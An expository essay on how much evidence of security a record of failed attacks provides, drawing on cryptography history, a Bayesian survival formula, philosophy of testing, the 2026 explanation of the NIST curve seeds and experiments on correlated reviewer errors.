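# How a record of surviving attack loses value when attackers become stronger

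## Why surviving attack counts as evidence of security

People who design ciphers, write software or train AI models often need to know whether a system would withstand attack. They usually find out by letting skilled people try to break it. The argument is that if experts have tried for years and failed, the system is probably sound. Cryptographers routinely reason this way. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (Leiden University, 2026) explains that the more attacks a scheme survives, the more they trust it. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a university textbook, advises designers to publish every detail of a new cryptosystem, let others review it at length, and put it to real use only if the reviewers find no flaws. Reviewers do sometimes find them, as happened with HAWK, an experimental signature scheme that its designers withdrew after an AI-assisted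 attack.

A system's record of surviving scrutiny is the history of known attempts to break it, all of which failed. This record is evidence that the system is secure, and sometimes very good evidence, depending on who made those attempts and who will make the next ones.

### Ciphers, signatures, software and AI models

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into text that an outsider cannot read. The method usually stays the same between messages, but the key changes. The key is a short secret that selects one of many versions of the method. In the Caesar cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one three places further on in the alphabet. The method is to shift every letter by the same number of places, and the key is three. Since the English alphabet allows only twenty-five useful shifts, anyone who knows the method can try them all in a few minutes. Cryptanalysis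 is the craft of reading ciphers without the key.

With a cipher of this kind, the two correspondents must agree on a key beforehand, which is awkward for strangers. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) pointed out that a network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk privately, so a thousand users would need 499,500 separate keys. They proposed public-key cryptography, in which each user has two matching keys, publishes the one that enciphers and keeps the one that deciphers. Anyone can then send that user a message that only the user can read. The scheme depends on the secret key being infeasible to compute from the published one, and their example of an infeasible computation was one requiring 10^100 instructions.

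A digital signature uses a similar pair of keys. The signer produces the signature with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the published one. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, the signature assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and it can be outside the cryptography. Schneier (1997), in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, mentions the Netscape web browser, whose security failed because of a bug in its random-number generator. The counterpart in AI models is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. Failed attempts to jailbreak a model can be part of the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

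### What ordinary use cannot show

Using most products shows that they work, but Schneier argued that no amount of ordinary testing will reveal a security flaw. In his examples, a user who prints a page from a word processor learns that the print function works, whereas an owner who opens a safe with the right combination learns nothing about how well it would resist a safecracker.

Surviving attack counts as evidence of security because attackers choose what goes wrong. Safety engineers guard against faults that occur at random, but a security engineer has an opponent who picks the worst fault at the worst moment and then does it again, as Schneier (1999) put it in *Security in the Real World*, a talk to security professionals. A thousand people chosen at random could use a product for a month and report every crash and confusing menu, and the maker would still not know whether it was secure.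 Schneier's favourite illustration was a gang of Californian art thieves who got past working door locks by cutting through the walls of houses with a chain saw.

Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation entitles them to declare it secure. A system with no known vulnerability may have none, or may have one that nobody has found yet. Herley had used the same six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which is what one would expect either if nobody could guess the password or if nobody had tried. Surviving a deliberate attack is better evidence of security than quiet use because somebody was looking for a failure.

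### Why proof seldom settles the matter

A mathematical proof of security would make much of this attacking unnecessary, and cryptographers tried early on to provide one. Diffie and Hellman recount that writers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries defended their ciphers by counting the astronomical number of possible keys. They counted correctly, but a large number of keys does not make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces letters according to a scrambled alphabet has about 4 × 10^26 keys, but a codebreaker does not have to try them one at a time, because the letter e makes up about 13 percent of English text and the symbol that stands for it is soon easy to identify. After enough failures of this sort, cryptographers came to distrust proof and relied on attack to certify a cipher.

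Claude Shannon proved that one cipher, the one-time pad, offers perfect secrecy. Its key is random, as long as the message, and used only once. Three intercepted letters could stand for "now", "and" or "the", and an eavesdropper could not work out which with any amount of computing. The pad needs too many keys to be practical for most purposes. Public-key systems cannot have this kind of security, because the published key determines the secret one and an attacker with unlimited computing power could search for it.

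Other proofs of security depend, as Herley notes, on assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Schneier told his audience that if a system had a valid proof, he would attack the proof's assumptions rather than its logic. Venona, the project in which American codebreakers read Soviet messages protected by one-time pads, is a good historical example. Shannon's proof that properly used one-time pads are secure was correct, but the Soviets had used them improperly.

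In 1976, Diffie and Hellman hoped that proof would again become the best way to certify that a cryptographic system is secure, but for most systems in use it has not. In the abstract of its standard for ML-DSA, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones, NIST writes only that the scheme "is believed to be secure". *Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts this as normal for the field. It proposes that security claims should develop as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy, as people find counterexamples to them.

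### Kerckhoffs's principle and Schneier's remark

Surviving attack is evidence of security only if the attackers had a fair chance. A rule that gives them one dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. One requirement, in the English version reprinted in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and may fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. By "the system" he meant the tables, code books and machines, as opposed to the key. Too many people handle these to keep them secret, and the enemy might capture a set in any engagement. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern formulation, that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Gantmann and Akhawe draw attention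 to a companion requirement that people tend to forget, that correspondents can change the key at will. An army can easily replace a stolen key, but it has to re-equip itself to replace a stolen method.

Kerckhoffs wrote the rule for designers, but it also affects how much evidence of security a failed attack provides. If the design was secret, the attackers may have failed only because they had never seen it, and one leak would remove the reason for trust. Their failure is evidence about the cipher itself when they knew everything except the key. Diffie and Hellman therefore called for skilled cryptanalysts to attack a system under the conditions most favourable to them, such as being able to choose messages and see how the system enciphers them.

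The attackers' skill also matters. In a memo to amateur cipher designers in *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) remarked that anyone, from a beginner to a leading expert, can design a cipher "that he himself can't break", but that it is hard to design one that nobody else can break after years of study. The remark is now called Schneier's law, though the observation is much older, and *Schneier's Law* (2011) quotes Charles Babbage making a similar complaint in 1864. Schneier also writes there that people who build a cipher they cannot break mistake their own failure for evidence that nobody can break it. A designer will already have closed every hole he knows how to look for, so he would fail to break his cipher whether it was good or bad.

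The 1998 memo includes a story about an amateur who patched his cipher each time a professional broke it and then brought it back. Eventually the professional laid out three envelopes, each containing an attack on the latest version. He told the amateur to take one and not to return until he had found the other two attacks, and the amateur never returned.

Governments have made the same mistake. Kerckhoffs tells of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, when the official in charge of the ciphers was away. The minister, who did not know the key, asked a staff officer to try to read the dispatch without it, and the officer succeeded within a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed the prevailing overconfidence in part on the complete absence of serious work on codebreaking. A cipher can go a long time without a known break when few people know how to look for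 one.

### Three meanings of "nobody broke it"

A record of surviving scrutiny reflects the strength of the attackers who tested the system. An attacker's strength is what they can find or do with a given amount of time and money, counting their skill, ideas, tools, computing power and access. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system is concerned with future attackers, who may be about as strong as the earlier ones or much stronger. They need to judge how likely those attackers are to fail, given that the earlier ones did.

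People use "nobody broke it" to make at least three claims. It can mean that the system has no flaw, that attackers like those who tried cannot find a flaw even if there is one, or that nobody will find a flaw while the system is in use.

The strongest of these claims is that no flaw exists, and for some useful systems it is known to be false. A hash function condenses a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a fingerprint. Cryptographers want it to be infeasible to find two texts with the same fingerprint, but such pairs must exist because there are more texts than fingerprints. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that for every hash function there is therefore a short, fast program that prints a matching pair, because the pair could be written into the program. When people call a hash function secure, they mean that nobody knows how to write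 that program.

Diffie and Hellman had already described a hidden weakness that can't be dismissed as unavoidable, as duplicates might be. They called a cipher "quasi secure" if an efficient method of breaking it exists but nobody, including its designer, can feasibly find the method. They wrote that, from a practical point of view, there is essentially no difference between such a cipher and a secure one. That seems right as long as finding the method remains infeasible. Stronger attackers might be able to find it, and the difference could then matter in practice even though the cipher itself had not changed.

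A record of surviving attack comes much closer to supporting a claim about attackers like those who have already tried, though their failure to break a system doesn't prove that they couldn't have. Schneier's firm once analysed a cipher for a client with no training in cryptography. It broke his design in a day, the repaired version in two days, and the next version as well. The fourth version withstood the full forty hours that the contract paid for, and the client went away happy. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, thought him in a way worse off than before, because he now had a written analysis to show to buyers and a cipher that might still be flawed but was no longer obviously so. The analysis was evidence that the cipher could withstand forty hours of work by people of that skill, but little evidence that it could withstand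 a team with a year to spend. Five months earlier, Schneier had written that years of analysis by the best cryptographers could "prove" an algorithm strong. In telling this story he was stricter, and held that a review can prove a cipher insecure but can never prove it secure.

Someone choosing a system mostly needs the claim about the period of use, and the length of that period matters a great deal. Kerckhoffs rejected the argument, made by some of his contemporaries, that a cipher is good enough if it takes the enemy three or four hours to read, because a field order needs to stay secret only that long. A besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him stays sensitive for much longer than a day, and an enemy who has worked out the key from one message can read every later message in that key at once. Naming a period also allows events to prove a claim wrong. Herley observes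 that "this password will be guessed" can never be shown false unless the speaker says by when. A defender can likewise make a claim that can be tested, such as "nobody will break this before 2036", although the result comes too late for the person who had to choose.

Even if attackers like these cannot find a flaw, we can conclude that nobody will find one while we depend on the system only if we also assume that later attackers will be no stronger and have no more time. Practitioners have long known not to assume this. In 1997, Schneier predicted that any comprehensive system would probably stay in service for five years or more and would face smarter attackers with faster computers and stronger motives. He advised designers to build in more security than they needed at the time. NIST has a standing board that re-examines its published cryptographic standards, starting with the Advanced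 Encryption Standard, the US government's standard cipher. NIST's *Review of the AES* (2021) explains that the board does this because cryptography advances quickly and new insights may alter the security of algorithms that have already passed review.

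## How much a failed attack should raise confidence

Suppose nobody has yet attacked a cipher, and a buyer puts the chance that it has a serious flaw at 30 percent. Experts then attack it and fail. The buyer should now think a flaw less likely, but how much less depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the experts would have found a flaw if there was one.

### The survival formula

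Suppose a thousand ciphers look alike to the buyer, but 300 have a flaw and 700 are sound. If the detection probability is 0.9, the experts break 270 of the flawed ciphers and miss the other 30. They break none of the sound ones, which have no flaw to find. That leaves 730 survivors, 30 of them flawed, so the probability that a surviving cipher has a flaw is 30/730, or about 4.1 percent.

With p for the chance of a flaw beforehand and d for the detection probability, the same calculation gives:

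chance of a flaw after survival = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The probability that a flaw exists, given that experts failed to find one, is a fraction. Its numerator is the chance that a flaw exists and the experts missed it. Its denominator is that chance plus the chance that no flaw exists.

To measure the strength of the evidence separately from the buyer's starting opinion, statisticians use the Bayes factor. Here it is how many times likelier survival is if the cipher is sound than if it is flawed. A sound cipher always survives and a flawed one survives with probability 1 − d, so the factor is 1/(1 − d). The buyer multiplies the odds by it. At d = 0.9, odds of 7 to 3 in favour of soundness become 70 to 3. For a buyer who starts at 30 percent, the results are:

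| Detection probability | Bayes factor for soundness | Chance of a flaw after survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.4% |

If the attackers had only a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw that was there, their failure should lower the buyer's estimate of the probability that a flaw exists only slightly, from 30 percent to 28.

People who agree on the Bayes factor can still reach very different conclusions about a cipher if they start with different priors. Suppose 99 in 100 amateur ciphers have a flaw. An amateur's cipher that survives an attack with d = 0.9 still has about a 91 percent chance of being flawed, although the same attack lowered the first buyer's estimate to 4 percent.

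Very high confidence is also hard to reach through failed attacks. A buyer who starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance of a flaw, and wants to lower that to one in a million, needs experts who would miss a flaw only two or three times in a million. It is hard to see how anyone could know that a team of reviewers is that reliable.

The formula assumes that the buyer would have heard about a successful attack. It also covers only the attackers who tried, and stronger attackers have a higher detection probability.

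### Why years count only through effort

A cipher's age does not appear in the formula, because time matters only in giving people a chance to search for flaws. If a cipher has spent thirty years in a drawer, nobody has looked for its flaws, so d is zero and the Bayes factor is 1.

Suppose that searchers find a given flaw at a steady rate r per year of expert work. The probability that they find it within E years of work is then d = 1 − exp(−rE). At a rate of 0.1, one year of work gives a detection probability of about 10 percent, ten give 63 percent, 23 give 90 percent and 46 give 99 percent. If the flaw is a hundred times harder to find, with a rate of 0.001, the same record of 46 years without a break gives a detection probability of only 4.5 percent, and our buyer's probability that the flaw exists falls from 30 percent to 29.

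The steady rate is a generous assumption, because a system may have several flaws and people tend to find the easy ones first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this effect in debugging. It cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ten years of running would have a 0.2 percent chance of exposing such a fault, and a 90 percent chance would take about 11,500 years. In the paper's test data for a command and control system, the total testing time by the 40th failure was about 22 times the average time the program could then run before failing. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to about 70.

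Adding reviewers helps less than it would if their misses were independent, for a similar reason. Two independent reviews with d = 0.9 each would together have d = 0.99. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar case in software, where separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that they will fail on different inputs. Experiments found that this improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Some flaws are probably difficult for everybody too, so a flaw that one good team has missed is more likely than most to be hard to find, and the next good team may well miss it too.

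### Counting rules and what they assume

People who have no estimate of the detection probability often just count trials. The oldest rule for doing this is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every success rate between zero and one as equally likely at the start. After n successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it fails is therefore one in twelve, or about 8 percent, after ten successes, and about 1 percent after a hundred. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule to a software development method that has always worked so far. Companies seldom have more than a few earlier projects to count, so the chance that the next one falls short remains considerable.

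Engineers and medical statisticians use the "rule of three" to bound a failure rate when n trials produce no failures. The rate is then below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so 300 clean trials give a bound of 1 percent. The rule works because a system with failure rate q gets through n trials with probability (1 − q)^n, which drops to 5 percent when nq is about 3. A system with a failure rate above 1 percent would therefore get through 300 trials less than one time in twenty. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

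Both rules assume that future trials resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that tests can predict a program's reliability only if they are statistically representative of the inputs it will meet in use. They add that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another from the results.

Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the kinds of attempt that have already failed. If 300 attempts to guess a password from a list of common words have failed, the success rate of such attempts is probably below 1 percent, but that figure does not apply to a colleague who has seen the password on a note. The rules also give every attempt the same weight, so 300 repetitions of one attempt count for as much as 300 different ones. By contrast, the repetitions would add nothing to d in the survival formula.

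Another difficulty is that a successful attack changes the failure rate. A machine part that fails once in a hundred trials will probably keep failing about that often, but an attacker who has found a method that works can use it repeatedly.

### Why failure-free running cannot show very high reliability

Even when the trials resemble one another, counting them stops being practical well before it can establish the reliability that some systems need. Civil airliners, for example, must have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

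In a simple model of software reliability, a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer begins by treating all rates as equally likely. After t0 hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run another t hours without one is t0/(t0 + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. Even odds of lasting another 10^9 hours would require 10^9 hours of failure-free running first, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

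Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually have some prior opinion of a program. They therefore worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without failure, that the program had a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 45.8 percent, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

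The survival formula may look more generous than Littlewood and Strigini's calculations because our buyer started with a different kind of belief. The buyer was already 70 percent sure that the cipher had no flaw before a single failed expert attack brought the chance of a flaw down to 0.4 percent. Littlewood and Strigini's observers spread their belief over a range of failure rates and gave no weight to a rate of exactly zero. In a later note, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observe that work to avoid and remove bugs is evidence that a program is perfect, and not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. They think that separating the two would help engineers collect more useful evidence. A buyer who starts at 70 percent therefore needs grounds for that figure, such as knowledge of the design or of how similar designs have fared,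 because the attack cannot supply them.

Faster computers have changed the practical limits somewhat. By 2011 engineers could simulate very long test runs, and Littlewood and Strigini thought the main doubt had shifted to the test equipment, including whatever decides if each output was correct. Automated attacks raise the same doubt, because a million extra runs add little if the tool cannot recognise the kind of break that matters. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being read as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody could ever justify a claim. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-critical software, recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate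 ultra-high reliability.

### Popper on corroboration, and Salmon's reply

Philosophers of science have long argued about what a theory gains by passing tests, and most of their positions carry over to ciphers. Karl Popper, whose philosophy *Guarantees in Security* recommends to the field, thought scientists should propose bold theories and then try hard to refute them. He called a theory that survives such attempts "corroborated", and he cared more about how severe the tests were than how many there were. He considered Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, although people have seen many black crows.

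*Rational Prediction* (Salmon, 1981) gives an example of a severe test. A physicist on an aeroplane asked a boy which way his helium balloon would move when the plane accelerated. The boy thought it would move backwards, as loose objects in the cabin do, but it moved forwards. The balloon was a good test of the rule that everything loose moves backwards, because things lighter than air often behave in the opposite way to heavy ones. If the rule was false, the balloon had a fair chance of showing it, whereas a dropped pencil would have had almost none.

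Popper denied that corroboration predicts anything. He described a theory's degree of corroboration as "a critical report on the quality of past performance". Arguing from past success to future success is induction, which Popper believed science could do without. Yet he also advised people to choose the best-tested theory when they have to act.

Salmon argued that if a theory's record has no bearing on the future, it gives no reason to prefer that theory when making a prediction. The philosopher John Watkins had defended Popper by saying that someone choosing between two otherwise equal theories should take the better corroborated one, having "nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that such a person could flip a coin, or choose the theory with fewer letters. Popper argued that nothing is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon replied that if no method has any justification, a believer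 in fortune cookies can equally claim that nothing is more rational than consulting them.

Salmon's objection seems right for someone choosing a cipher, which is the kind of practical situation that worried him. If the record only reports the past, it cannot help someone whose messages have to stay secret next year. The survival formula shows that this person is relying on a prior chance of a flaw, an estimate of d and, for any forecast, a view about who will attack next, though it doesn't solve the philosophical problem of induction.

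Salmon's argument does not depend on how skilled the testers were. Popper rejected one proposed measure of a hypothesis's probability partly because its value would depend on the experimenter's training and skill, which he thought made it hopelessly subjective. With ciphers this dependence is hard to avoid, because d depends on the attackers as well as on the cipher.

### Mayo's severe tests

Popper held that a result corroborates a theory only if it comes from "sincere efforts to overthrow" it, but he admitted that he could not make sincerity a formal requirement. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo thinks this leaves out the essential point. In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, Mayo (2006) criticizes Popper's followers, particularly Alan Musgrave, for saying that it is reasonable to believe whichever theory has best withstood serious criticism.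 The best-tested theory may have had hardly any testing. For example, the first theory in a field has no competitors, so it is the best tested by default.

Popper's more formal conditions compared a theory with its existing rivals. Mayo objects that the true theory may be a rival nobody has thought of, and that rival might make the test result just as likely. She therefore asks how likely the claim was to pass if it was false. A test is severe if it would almost certainly have exposed the error, so an attack on a cipher is a severe test only if d is close to 1. Under Mayo's principle, surviving an attack with d = 0.1 is not evidence of soundness. The Bayesian calculation treats it as very weak evidence, so the two approaches differ little in practice.

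Mayo holds that the value of a passed test depends on what the tester could have found. Sincere effort does not make up for an inability to find flaws, since Schneier's amateurs were presumably sincere when they tried and failed to break their own ciphers.

People can check whether a test was severe without relying on its result. Mayo gives the example of two directories of books in print, each with a statement on its first page that readers should accept what it lists. Only one deserves their trust, because its compilers check carefully with the publishers while the other's are careless and out of date. A reader can find this out without relying on either directory. Similarly, a buyer can judge reviewers by how often they find flaws in ciphers that others already know are broken. The reviewers' failure to break a new cipher doesn't show how good they are, since incompetent reviewers would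 also have failed.

Mayo and the Bayesians disagree more seriously about the starting probability, which her account does not use. She rejects the assumption that to justify a claim one must show it to be true or probable. If 99 in 100 amateur ciphers have a flaw, one that survives an attack with d = 0.99 still has about a one-half chance of being flawed. By Mayo's standard it has passed a severe test, which is a fair description of the test, but a buyer deciding whether to use the cipher would still want to know the chance of a flaw.

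### Absence of evidence

If a search had any chance of succeeding, finding nothing is at least some evidence that there was nothing to find. People often object that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined this slogan in 2009 by comparing two likelihoods, the probability that a search finds nothing if the thing is there and the probability that it finds nothing if the thing is not. A farmer who looks across a field and sees no cow has excellent evidence that it contains no cow, but seeing no vole after an equally careful look tells him very little, because he could easily miss one.

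Applied to ciphers, this comparison gives a Bayes factor of 1/(1 − d), so the value of a failed attack depends on the attacker's ability. The slogan is therefore close to the truth for weak attackers and badly wrong for strong ones. Like Mayo's severity, a comparison of likelihoods does not use the prior probability of a flaw, so the buyer cannot learn from it how probable a flaw is now.

### Attacks that nobody has thought of

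Breaking a cipher often takes a new idea, so an attack can fail because the attacker lacked one. Philosophers have debated a similar case in science, where researchers trust a theory partly because they have looked hard for an alternative and found none. Particle physicists had long reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism and expected to observe it at the Large Hadron Collider before they had direct evidence. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) examines when such reasoning is valid.

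Dawid and colleagues supposed that a theory has an unknown number of satisfactory alternatives. The more alternatives there are, the likelier scientists are to find one, and the less likely it is that their existing theory is right. A search that finds nothing therefore suggests that there are few alternatives, which makes the existing theory more credible. Dawid and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search always raises the probability that the theory fits all past and future observations. The proof works even for someone who suspects that the number of alternatives is infinite, as long as they are not certain.

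The theorem does not specify how much the probability rises, which depends partly on the searchers' ability. Dawid and colleagues include a separate variable that covers the difficulty of the problem and the scientists' cleverness and resources. A failed search makes it more likely that the problem was too hard for them, and it may support that conclusion more strongly than the theory itself.

A buyer who doesn't know how good a review team is faces the same ambiguity. Suppose he thinks the team is equally likely to be thorough, with d = 0.9, or perfunctory, with d = 0.1, and again starts with a 30 percent chance of a flaw. If the team finds nothing, his confidence that the cipher is sound should rise from 70 to 82 percent, and his suspicion that the team is perfunctory should rise from 50 to 57 percent. If the same team makes a second, separate attempt of the same quality and fails again,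 his confidence rises only about three more points, to 85 percent.

Philosophers still dispute how much support the no-alternatives argument can give a theory. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, who think that only observations of what a theory describes can support it. Tushar Menon argued that the effect is significant only if the starting probabilities for the number of alternatives are implausible. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful field of research.

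Kyle Stanford raised a more general challenge. He argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. This is the problem of unconceived alternatives. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends it as a deep point about science against a critic who had called it a red herring. If Stanford is right, even very able people who searched for alternatives and failed had a low probability of detecting them. His argument concerns the limits of a whole community at a given time more than the talent of any one tester. For a cipher, the unconceived alternative is an attack that no cryptographer has yet imagined, as with the ciphers that Diffie and Hellman called "quasi secure".

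Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at the track record of similar theories in the same research programme. If those theories have usually gone on to pass their tests, that is a reason to think that the theory in question has few alternatives too. A buyer could similarly ask how many ciphers of the same family, after surviving the same amount of expert attack, later turned out to have a flaw. This seems the most promising way to put a number on the danger of unimagined attacks, but the counting rules still apply. Even if ten earlier ciphers had all held up, the rule of succession would give the next one a one in twelve chance of failing, and that figure depends on cryptographers continuing to have new ideas at about the same rate as before.

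In *Realism and the absence of rivals*, Dellsén answers Stanford with a probabilistic analysis of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He argues that the probability of a theory having an equally good rival depends heavily on social and historical facts, such as how scientific communities are organised. If so, a buyer cannot take one rate of unimagined attacks from the history of science and apply it to every cipher. The buyer has to find out how the people who study the relevant kind of cipher work.

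## Who tried, how hard, and who would have told us

Buyers seldom know how likely past scrutiny of a system was to detect a flaw. They usually guess this probability from the system's age, its fame and the lack of bad news, and they tend to guess too high. Fewer people may have tried to break the system than buyers suppose, those who tried may all have overlooked the same flaw, and anyone who succeeded may have kept quiet.

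### An old puzzle that few people had worked on

In October 2026 an AI model explained where some widely used numbers came from, a question cryptographers had left open for about 25 years. The answer didn't break any cryptography, and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the developer's own account, says readers need not do anything differently. The puzzle is a useful case because the people who worked on it said publicly what they were trying.

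The numbers belong to the NIST elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation whose points a computer can easily combine but cannot easily separate again, and ECDSA, a signature scheme that protects much of the web, depends on that difficulty. When NIST published its curves in 2000, it gave a "seed" for each. Anyone can put the seed through a hash function and check that it leads to the published curve. The designers therefore could not have written down a curve they liked, but they could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, which did not explain them. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) adds that people were warier because the NSA was widely believed to be behind another NIST standard, a random-number generator that many cryptographers came to regard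 as deliberately weakened.

The usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and had then forgotten the wording. Solinas tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none matched. After he died in 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he called on password crackers, who are experts at guessing hashed phrases, but warned that the second-hand memories might be wrong. Some Ethereum developers added to the prize in *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty* and set out to find the same kind of hidden input. According to Owen, Anthropic employees also searched for the phrase and found nothing.

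The memories were wrong. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, without mentioning the phrase, and that it found the solution in under thirty minutes. Claude guessed that a 1990s program had produced the seeds with an ordinary random-number generator of the time, and it looked for traces of one. The seeds were the output of such a generator, started from the computer's clock on various dates between May 1997 and April 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the program to check this. The seed of P-256, one of the most used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

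Before October 2026, the known attempts to explain the seeds had mostly consisted of guessing sentences. The true answer was a clock reading, so guessing sentences had zero probability of detecting it, however much computing went into the work. The lack of an explanation after a quarter of a century therefore didn't show that the explanation was lost or very well hidden.

The model's ability presumably deserves some of the credit, but we can't tell how much from a single case. Still, the generator was a standard part of C programming libraries, and the main mathematical method Claude used to work backwards from its output dates from 1982. A specialist who had suspected a generator could probably have done the same twenty years earlier.

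The discovery also replaced an argument from surviving scrutiny with a better one. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA could have exploited its choice of seeds only if it knew of a large class of weak curves, and that such a class would hardly have escaped more than 15 years of cryptanalysis. Their argument is good, but it depends on how hard people had looked. Valsorda can now limit how many seeds the NSA had to choose from. Even if it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it, it would have had only about a billion seeds. It could not have counted on finding a weak curve unless at least one curve in a billion or so was weak. Valsorda notes that this rules out a technique for hiding a weakness that Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, which needed vastly more choice. Nobody knows why whoever ran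 the program passed over about half of the usable seeds.

### Reputation and effort

A system can be famous without being well tested. The Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount set by a keyword, was long known as "the indecipherable cipher". A *Scientific American* supplement still described it as impossible to translate in 1917, although Friedrich Kasiski had published a general way to break it in 1863. Charles Babbage had broken it about a decade before Kasiski but never published his method.

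A strong reputation may even reduce the number of attempts. A researcher choosing a problem for the next two years may avoid a cipher that everybody thinks is unbreakable, because they would probably finish with nothing to publish. Onlookers, meanwhile, assume that everybody is attacking it. The same pessimism can apparently affect AI models. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who complained, while prompting a model to attack AES, that models think the task is impossible "so they don't try".

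Fame can also attract attackers, because breaking AES would make a cryptographer's career. A buyer therefore can't tell from reputation alone whether a system has had more or less scrutiny than its rivals. He can count the published attempts, including partial attacks on weakened versions, and see who made them and when.

### Reviewers who miss the same flaws

The people who hunted for the phrase shared a belief, and reviewers of a cipher or a program often share many. The buyer in the earlier example lowered his estimate of the chance of a flaw from 30 percent to 4.1 percent after a review with a detection probability of 0.9 found nothing. Suppose he now pays a second, equally good team, which also finds nothing. If its misses are independent of the first team's, it had a 90 percent chance of finding a flaw that the first team missed, and his estimate falls to 0.4 percent. If it misses exactly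 the same flaws as the first team, his estimate stays at 4.1 percent.

He needs to know how likely the second team is to find a flaw that the first team missed. If that chance is one in two, his estimate comes to 2.1 percent. He cannot work out that chance from the second team's overall success rate, because flaws that one good team has missed tend to be hard to find.

The best-known measurement of shared mistakes concerns the separately written programs that Littlewood and Strigini discussed. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer accepts the answer that most of the programs give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor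 at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million test cases.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on roughly 130 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, almost ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Some of the students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same inputs.

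Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that some of the critics had misdescribed it, and said they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their result doesn't make extra versions useless. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. A second review may lower the buyer's 4.1 percent by a percentage point or two, but he should not expect it to divide the figure by ten.

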